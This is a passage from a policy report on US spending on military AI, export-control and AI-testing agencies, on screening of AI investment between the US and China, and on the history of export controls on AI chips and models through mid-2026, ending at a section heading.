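Most of this money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Pentagon requested $350 billion through reconciliation, as one-time money on top of its annual budget. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the $350 billion includes the whole AI Arsenal request and $53.6 billion for drones and drone defences. Congress funds hundreds of programme lines, few of them labelled AI, so there is no official enacted total to compare with these requests.

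The budget of BIS, the export control agency, covers far more than AI. It roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. About 60% of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, mainly for controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine and for a new office that screens foreign technology in American supply chains. The AI argument became prominent later. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, cited the global AI race to justify a request for $303 million, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A House committee backed the full sum, $112 million more than the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), but Congress enacted $235 million.

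BIS asked for $450 million for 2027, according to the client note *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Most of the increase is for enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) asked to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its officers abroad from 25 to 65.

CAISI, which tests AI models, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For 2026 Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI and "up to" $10 million on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISI at $11.0 million, rising to $28.0 million in the 2027 request, although the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST officials justified CAISI's increase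 partly by appealing to American dominance over foreign competitors, so the race framing now helps to fund testing too.

There is even less money for international work on AI safety. In November 2024, when the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, it announced $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, USAID, for work on safe AI in partner countries. The Trump administration dismantled USAID the next year. None of the 2027 figures above includes a budget line for safety work with China.

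| Budget | Fiscal year | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, AI and machine learning | 2020 | $927 million | Requested | Pentagon request |
| Pentagon, unmanned and autonomous systems | 2020 | $3.7 billion | Requested | Pentagon request |
| Pentagon, AI | 2025 | $1.8 billion | Requested | Pentagon request |
| Pentagon, autonomy | 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested | Pentagon request |
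| Pentagon, AI and CJADC2 | 2027 | $58.5 billion | Requested, $46.0 billion as one-time money | Department of War |
| Pentagon, autonomous systems | 2027 | $54.0 billion | Requested, $39.2 billion as one-time money | Department of War |
| BIS | 2025 | $191 million | Enacted | Export Compliance Daily |
| BIS | 2026 | $235 million | Enacted | Torres |
| BIS | 2027 | $450 million | Requested | Torres |
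| CAISI | 2026 | $11.0 million | Current budget | NIST |
| CAISI | 2027 | $28.0 million | Requested | NIST |
| AI safety work abroad | 2025 | $3.8 million | Announced | USAID |

The Pentagon's 2027 request for AI totals $58.5 billion, about 2,090 times the $28 million requested for CAISI. The ratio falls to about 450 without the AI Arsenal, and to about 80 if only Pentagon AI research is counted. Even the lowest ratio is large, but computing centres would cost more than a team of evaluators in any country, and the Pentagon also pays for its own testing out of its total.

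The ratio is weak evidence of whether Washington could reach an agreement with Beijing, since the lower steps of cooperation cost little. CAISI's size matters more for joint technical work, which would divert some of its few evaluators.

### How a budget line lasts

When Congress misses the October deadline for annual funding bills, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at the previous year's level. The Pentagon has begun 21 of the last 27 fiscal years under a continuing resolution or in a shutdown, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Existing programmes continue without anyone having to argue for them again, but the Pentagon cannot start new ones or raise production rates unless Congress writes in an exception.

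One-time money from reconciliation does not carry over in this way. Jules Hurst, the acting budget chief, said the Pentagon used it anyway because it allowed more flexibility over when to spend and suited one-off increases and fast-changing technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Here’s what’s at risk if the Pentagon’s $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026).

The House's budget plan in July provided for only $60 billion of the $350 billion, and the Senate put off its vote. By November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, judged that Congress had run out of time for reconciliation, as Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*.

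Senate Republicans instead moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the annual budget in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. New multi-year munitions contracts, missile defence, F-35 fighters and drones come to about $61 billion. If all of that counts towards the $69 billion, little is left for the $46 billion AI Arsenal. The senators argued in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

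Congress also passes a defence authorization act every year, which sets policy but doesn't provide money. The act amends existing law, so a reporting duty or restriction from an earlier act stays in force until Congress repeals it.

Contracts make a programme harder to stop. Hurst said the Pentagon was using new multi-year munitions deals to make contractors invest their own capital for the first time, according to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026). A company that has built a factory for a ten-year order has a strong reason to defend the order. The drone request includes $16.9 billion for purchases that would also signal demand to industry. Pierson had to infer such intentions from history, but officials wrote in a budget document that money for Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence project, would create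 "irreversible momentum" and "lock in progress".

The Pentagon also asked for $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which could invest in AI hardware, among other things. It plans to sustain the fund with investment returns, without asking Congress for more money.

Permanent staff used to be among the safest parts of a federal budget. The second Trump administration has cut the workforce of many agencies, so new posts at BIS would protect its budget less than they once did. The bureau's caseload may protect its budget better. Kessler told the House that his officials had more leads than they could handle and that fines had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. More investigators will probably find more cases, which the bureau can cite in its next request.

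### From Replicator to DAWG

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Congress and the Pentagon found about $500 million for it in fiscal 2024, partly by moving money from other programmes. Replicator struggled to meet its targets, and in late 2025 the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command (DroneXL, 2026), where it became the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

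The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Only about $1 billion of that was in the annual budget. Officials said they did not want to commit to buying one design for years because drones change within weeks (DefenseScoop, 2026). This keeps the military from depending on a particular drone, but the office that buys them still becomes permanent.

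In September Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who works on the drone effort, warned that it would lose momentum if Congress provided no money. The Senate's November draft included an additional $3 billion for DAWG, to build more of the work into the annual budget. That is about a twentieth of the request, but more than thirteen times the group's 2026 budget. If it becomes law, later continuing resolutions will maintain that funding.

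Replicator has survived a change of party in the White House, missed targets and a change of name. That fits path dependence, but the war in Ukraine has shown since 2022 how much cheap drones matter, so a planner with no attachment to the programme might have asked for the money too.

### Who gains, and what they have asked for

Defence software firms gain most directly. Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of that contract to about $1.3 billion. Smaller companies, including Edgerunner AI and Swarmbotics AI, filed lobbying disclosures in early 2026 on AI in the defence budget and authorization act, according to Legis1.

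The leading AI laboratories are newer to this market. In July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon contracts on the same scale as Anthropic's. Fudan University notes that in May 2026, two months after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the department announced agreements with eight firms, including SpaceX and OpenAI, to use their AI on its classified networks. Under NSPM-11, such firms could lose that work if they set limits on it as Anthropic did. Dependence on the Pentagon has not silenced them on everything. Altman backed a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, while OpenAI held one of these agreements.

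Chip plants are the clearest case of local interests defending a policy. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise factories in the United States, partly on national security grounds. Shortly before the 2024 election, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said his party would probably try to repeal it. He was speaking near Syracuse, New York, where the chipmaker Micron was planning a huge plant. Brandon Williams, the local Republican congressman, objected at once, and Johnson backed down the same day. In March 2025 Trump urged Congress to scrap the act, but Congress kept it and that summer raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. Subsidies like these have little direct bearing on safety talks, because a plant in New York can keep running whatever the United States and China agree about testing models.

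Compliance lawyers benefit when export rules become stricter or more complicated. In *More Guards, No Guides*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin told clients that the BIS request reads like "a declaration of war on export violations". This is marketing rather than lobbying, and many of these lawyers' clients would prefer lighter rules.

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a letter urging the spending committees to fund the $215 million increase for BIS (ARI 2026). ARI says it had also led a coalition of two dozen organisations and companies asking for more money for NIST. The same group thus wants both stronger controls on chips for China and more safety testing, so supporters of the two policies don't form entirely separate camps. Some think tanks also have a financial interest in defence spending. The Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, counted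 about $35 million in donations from Pentagon contractors to leading foreign policy think tanks over five years, with CSIS among the largest recipients. These donations don't prove that contractors shaped the research, since they may fund analysts who already agree with them.

Some companies also have a financial interest in opposing the controls. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wants to sell in China, and in late 2025 it lobbied against a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers first. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence act. Other companies have broken the rules. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments. Nvidia is worth far more than any defence contractor, so the industry with most at stake in AI partly opposes the measures that the race argument supports.

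### Chinese state funding

China publishes no total for state spending on AI, and its published defence budget has no AI line. The largest known sums are in investment funds. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, from the finance ministry and state banks. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. The chip fund is one of its backers, so adding the two counts some money twice. In March 2025 officials announced a venture fund that aims to raise 1 trillion yuan over twenty years, including money from local governments and private investors, for AI and other technologies.

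Researchers have tried to estimate the rest from company records and research grants. Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese government funds invested about $912 billion in companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2023, roughly a fifth of it in AI. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated that China's public spending on AI research in 2018 was between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, including $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for military research. Commentators at the time were quoting totals in the tens of billions, and American officials were citing Chinese spending as a reason to spend more themselves.

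## How did AI become a matter for investment screening?

Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all deals in those companies. The 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, but the records do not separate the Americans' share from that of their co-investors. Almost nothing in American law restricted such deals at the time. The United States did screen foreign investment coming into the country, and officials could review a deal and stop it on security grounds. Congress first extended this older system to AI companies.

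### Foreign money coming in

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses. President Gerald Ford set it up in 1975, and in 1988 Congress let the president block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. For thirty years that power covered only deals that gave a foreign buyer control, so a Chinese fund could buy a tenth of a Californian start-up, take a seat on its board and see its unpublished work without review.

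Congress closed that gap in August 2018 with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), part of the same defence act that created Schmidt's AI commission. The committee can now also review minority stakes in companies that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in decisions. "Critical technologies" mostly means items on the export control lists, so the committee's reach grows whenever officials add to those lists. Sensitive data includes genetic test results, as well as health, financial or location records on more than a million people. An AI company may be covered because of its technology or its training data, although AI is not a category of its own.

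A full case can take up to 120 days:

1. The parties file a notice. Most filings are voluntary, but some are compulsory, for example when the company's technology would need an export licence to reach the buyer. The committee can also call in a deal that nobody filed, even years after it closed.
2. The committee reviews the deal for 45 days.
3. If doubts remain, it investigates for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. It may offer to clear the deal on conditions, such as limits on who can see the source code.
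4. If the parties neither accept conditions nor withdraw, the committee refers the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

Presidents have blocked or unwound only about a dozen deals since 1990, because most parties give up before a case reaches the president. In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment in Rain, a Californian start-up backed by Sam Altman that designed AI chips modelled on the brain. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the committee had made Prosperity7 sell its stake. The committee keeps its cases confidential and gave no public reason, but American officials worried at the time that Gulf investors might pass technology on to China.

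Washington now wants to make investment screening easier for investors it trusts. In February 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on a faster track for them in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

### American money going out

Members of Congress had been proposing limits on American investment in China since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 for a measure that would only have required investors to report certain deals, but it did not become law. On August 9 President Biden acted without Congress, declaring a national emergency and ordering the Treasury to restrict investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

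The Treasury wrote the detailed rule and set up an Office of Global Transactions to run it. The rule took effect on January 2, 2025, eighteen days before Biden left office. Unlike under CFIUS, no official approves deals in advance. Investors must make reasonable inquiries and decide for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or neither. They report notifiable deals within 30 days after closing.

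For AI, the dividing lines depend on what a system is for and how much computation was used to train it. The thresholds come from the rule now in force, the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*. The last column gives the Treasury's October 2026 proposal.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule since January 2025 | Proposed rule |
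|---|---|---|
| AI intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI trained mainly on biological sequences, with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notifiable | Prohibited |
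| Other AI trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Any other AI | No duty | Prohibited |

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well above the threshold for reporting an investment but only a third of the threshold for prohibiting one. On computation alone, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek, whose models alarmed Washington in early 2025, and told the Treasury afterwards.

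The Treasury now proposes to drop the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single measure to pick out the advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The proposal would prohibit investment in companies that develop any "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's new name for an AI system. Rhodium Group reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including robots, drones and agent software.

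### From an order to a statute

Biden's order rested on a national emergency that expires unless the president renews it each year, so Trump could have let the scheme end. Instead, in February 2025 he told the Treasury to consider extending it to more sectors. In December 2025 Congress put the scheme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of that year's defence authorization act. The sanctions research firm Kharon reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the act would help stop American savings from building up China's military and economy.

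Congress's early drafts of the law used definitions that the Treasury later revised, and nearly all the changes in the final text seem intended to match the wording of the Treasury's rule, according to the law firm Covington (2025). This resembles what Pierson described, since lawyers and investors had already learned one set of definitions and changing them would have meant extra work. But the Senate had backed a similar scheme by a huge majority before Biden signed his order, so the order probably shaped the law's details more than it built support for it.

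The act added Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors. It left the technical details to the Treasury, which has also proposed adding biotechnology. The scheme expires after seven years, and until then only Congress can abolish it, although the president can exempt activities in the national interest. Congress authorized up to $150 million to run it, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

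Comments on the proposal are due December 7, 2026, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by March 13, 2027. The current rule stays in force until then. The new rule would not apply to earlier deals, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). Bessent announced the proposal on October 22, four weeks before he announced the understanding on military AI reached at Shenzhen.

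### An example: backing a Chinese safety-testing company

Suppose an American foundation wants to put $500,000 into a private company in Shanghai that builds safety tests for AI models. The foundation is a "US person", and the rule has no exemption for charities. The company is incorporated in China, which makes it a "person of a country of concern". What remains is whether it develops an AI system, and that depends on how its tests work:

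- If it writes test questions and experts mark the answers by hand, it develops no AI system, and neither the present rule nor the proposed one restricts the deal.
- If it trains a small model to mark the answers, it does develop one. A model with a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, a seventeenth of the reporting threshold. The foundation has no duty today, but the proposed rule would prohibit the deal.
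- If it builds an automated attacker that tries to break into networks, to learn whether a model could help hackers, it is probably making a penetration testing tool. The deal is notifiable today, and the proposed rule would prohibit it.

The present definition of an AI system includes any software that operates "in whole or in part" using one. In 2024 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, asked the Treasury to remove this part of the definition (USCBC, 2024), but it stayed. A company that only sends its questions to another company's model for marking may therefore count as developing an AI system. This hardly matters under the present rule, because most such products fall below the thresholds. Under the proposed rule, it could decide whether the foundation may invest at all. It is also unclear whether a company that adapts a large open model must count the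 computation used to train the original.

Whether the rule applies depends as much on the form of the payment as on the technology. The rule covers buying shares, making loans that can convert into shares or that carry a share of the profits, setting up a joint venture, and investing through a fund. It does not cover a plain grant, which gives the funder no ownership or board seat. That will probably remain the case, since the law firm Steptoe finds that the act largely keeps the existing types of transaction. Working together on the tests could still require an export licence.

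The exceptions would not help much. One covers publicly traded shares, but this company is private. Another covers a passive stake of up to $2 million in an investment fund, but if the fund is American, its managers have duties of their own. The proposal also has a $50,000 floor. According to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), the rule would apply only above that amount. But according to Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026), smaller investments would be exempt only from the duty to notify, so prohibited ones would stay prohibited. The act provides for advisory opinions, but Skadden expects them to be narrow.

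In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 because a subsidiary had not reported a $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics firm, according to AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026). Given the risk of such fines, a cautious foundation would probably make a grant instead of an investment, or provide no funding.

### Does restricting the money work?

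China has plenty of capital, so the case for restricting American investment rests mainly on the help investors provide besides money. An experienced investor helps a start-up hire engineers, introduces it to customers and other backers, and makes it look credible. Biden's order named such intangible benefits as part of the threat. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

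Opponents argue that sanctions and export controls can already deal with the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). But sanctions apply to companies the government has already identified, and a two-year-old start-up is unlikely to be among them. The more serious objection to the new proposal is its breadth. A flat ban treats a company that makes missile guidance the same as one that uses AI to sort parcels, and American investors lose their view of what both companies are doing.

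There is little evidence on whether screening affected investment. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the scheme's first 21 months, or about 57 a year. That matches the yearly average in Weinstein and Luong's count, but the two figures measure different things, because the Treasury's includes chip companies and omits deals in small AI systems, which nobody has to report. American venture investment in China had also fallen steeply before the order, as Beijing cracked down on its own technology companies. Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known American venture firms, announced in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm. Investors may have been anticipating the rules, which Washington had debated for years, so the fall doesn't show whether screening had an effect.

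American investors also complain that their foreign competitors face no such limits. Rhodium Group expects the administration to respond by pressing trading partners to adopt similar rules.

### Britain and the European Union

European governments have so far concentrated on screening inbound investment. Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, requires buyers to notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of seventeen sectors. AI is one of them, but only for companies working on advanced robotics, cybersecurity, or recognising or tracking people and objects. The first deal ministers blocked under the act, in July 2022, was not a takeover but a licence for a Beijing company to use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology.

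Each EU member state makes its own decisions on foreign investments, and since 2020 a common system has let governments warn each other about deals. In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen foreign investments in certain sectors, including AI. In January 2025, the European Commission asked member states to review outbound investments in AI, chips and quantum technology made since 2021, a much weaker measure than US-style prohibitions.

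### China and the Manus deal

In China, too, an office run by the commerce ministry and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), has examined foreign investment for security risks since January 2021. Its best-known AI case is Manus, an agent that the company Butterfly Effect launched in March 2025 to carry out tasks such as web research for users.

American officials noticed Manus first. The Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it that spring, and the Treasury examined whether the deal broke the new outbound rule. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, which let it get around the American limits on investing in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify its review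 after the move. It thinks the Manus case is probably why the new proposal covers any company under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person, wherever the company is registered.

Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion in December 2025. In the spring of 2026, China's NDRC ordered it to undo the purchase on national security grounds, although Manus was by then a Singapore company. China Money Network describes the order as an effort to keep American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the purchase.

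Both governments now judge an AI company by who founded and runs it rather than where it is registered. Chinese founders who stay in China would lose American investors under the proposed rule, and those who move abroad may still need Beijing's permission to sell their companies.

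## How did US export controls come to cover AI?

Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS controls goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. BIS extended these rules to AI in stages, first to particular Chinese companies, then to chips, then to two AI models, and finally to computing power that customers rent over the internet.

### How a control works

A seller of Nvidia's H200, a chip that companies use to train and run large AI models, first looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where AI chips fall under code 3A090. The entry depends on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The strictest part of the entry starts at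 a TPP of 4,800.

The seller then checks the destination. The regulations sort countries into groups, and group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. For AI chips, the buyer's parent company matters as much as its address, so a seller needs the same licence to supply a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary as to supply the parent.

BIS reviews some licence applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless the applicant can show a strong reason to approve. H200 sales to China fell under a presumption of denial until January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved them to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

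The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, but US export controls still apply to the chip in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the US controls a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant that depends on American equipment. Every factory able to make such chips depends on American equipment. Foreign goods that only contain American parts are usually not controlled if those parts make up no more than a quarter of the value.

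The regulations also apply to knowledge. If Nvidia gave a Chinese engineer in its California office unpublished, controlled design information about the H200, the law would treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export." The rule covers technology and source code, so the engineer could still use the chip. The regulations do not cover published research.

BIS can also single out companies. When it puts a foreign firm on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to sell to it. It can send an "is informed" letter telling one exporter that certain transactions now require a licence. A letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it.

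### Who decides

Under a 1995 executive order, BIS shares licence applications with the Defense, State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce official, makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries and then to one of cabinet secretaries, both of which decide by majority vote. The final appeal is to the president. The whole process is meant to take at most 90 days.

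A separate committee of the same departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, runs the Entity List. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so any one department can block a removal. This rule is older than the AI controls and would make listings hard to undo whatever officials thought about an AI race.

The other departments cannot use these votes to block a new rule or letter from BIS, though Commerce normally consults them.

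### From company names to chips

From 2001 to 2018, BIS had no permanent export control law to enforce, and presidents kept its regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. Congress passed a permanent law, the Export Control Reform Act, in August 2018. It also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that mattered to national security but were missing from the control lists. That November, BIS asked for public comment on fourteen fields, including AI, and many companies and universities warned that broad controls would harm research. The only AI control BIS issued soon afterward, in January 2020, covered software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images.

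In the meantime BIS relied on the Entity List, which restricts exports only to the parties it names. It added the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019. That October it added several AI companies, including SenseTime, citing the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang.

The idea of applying export controls to all of China came partly from people worried about AI safety. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay hostile to the controls, traces them to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark had discussed computing power in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which was concerned with misuse by anyone. According to the essay, the concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, with help from analysts who had left a Georgetown University centre to join the White House and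 the Commerce Department. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, officials turned a risk into a threat.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told an event held by Eric Schmidt's new organisation that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had just told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. On October 7 it turned the letters into a general rule, which also covered chipmaking tools and parts for Chinese supercomputers. The chip controls applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

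Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip with slower links but the same processing power. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the link-speed test with one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Nvidia then designed the H20.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | Licence for China under October 2022 rule | Licence for China under October 2023 rule |
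|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

A chip with the H20's performance density would have needed an export licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was 2,400 or higher, so Nvidia had kept the H20's TPP 32 points below that threshold. The US government stopped H20 sales by letter in April 2025.

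The October 2023 changes closed a second gap, which had let Chinese companies buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. In a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS revised its controls on chipmaking machines. BIS explained in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* that the two rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips.

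Chinese manufacturers could still buy foreign memory and equipment for their own AI chips. In December 2024 BIS added eight entries to the control list and revised eight more, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The changes covered chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. BIS also claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

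Another gap had come to light that autumn, when the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component made by TSMC, which had no licence to supply Huawei. An intermediary had apparently placed the order. In January 2025 BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required chipmakers and chip packagers to presume that any advanced processor was a controlled AI chip. They could overcome the presumption if BIS trusted the designer, or if a reliable packager confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with about 80 billion in the H200.

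By then the largest remaining gap was that smugglers could buy chips in countries where exports needed no licence and ship them to China. In the same month, days before Biden left office, BIS published a rule that required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain and Japan, kept nearly free access, while embargoed countries remained barred. Most others received quotas of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. BIS wanted to keep AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

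That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, which left companies unsure about older requirements that the rule had restated. One was the licence requirement for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, which BIS reaffirmed on May 31, 2026. Those subsidiaries may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences for about eighteen months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), although Trump officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the controls.

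### The letter to Anthropic

The worldwide rule would also have been the first to control AI models themselves. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most countries. BIS never enforced that part either, and it first restricted a model by letter.

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, its most advanced models at the time. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all users, as the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes.

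Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters account summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

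Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Cyber Security News. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require licences for items that could serve military intelligence in certain countries. A clause of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

Neither fits easily. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, but Lutnick restricted nearly every foreigner, including citizens of allied states. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay adds that Anthropic might have claimed the exemption for published software, since it had already released Fable widely.

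A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Customers send questions and receive answers, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. According to Lawfare, export controls have not traditionally covered this kind of foreign use of American software, so the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend them. Commerce could argue that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, for example if they explain how to build tools for cyberattacks. Whether that could justify a ban on all foreign users depends on how reliably Anthropic's filters block such answers.

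Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can check a chip's serial number in a warehouse, but someone abroad needs only an account to use a model. Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 on June 26 and withdrew the whole requirement four days later, so the legal question stayed open.

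### The November 2026 rule

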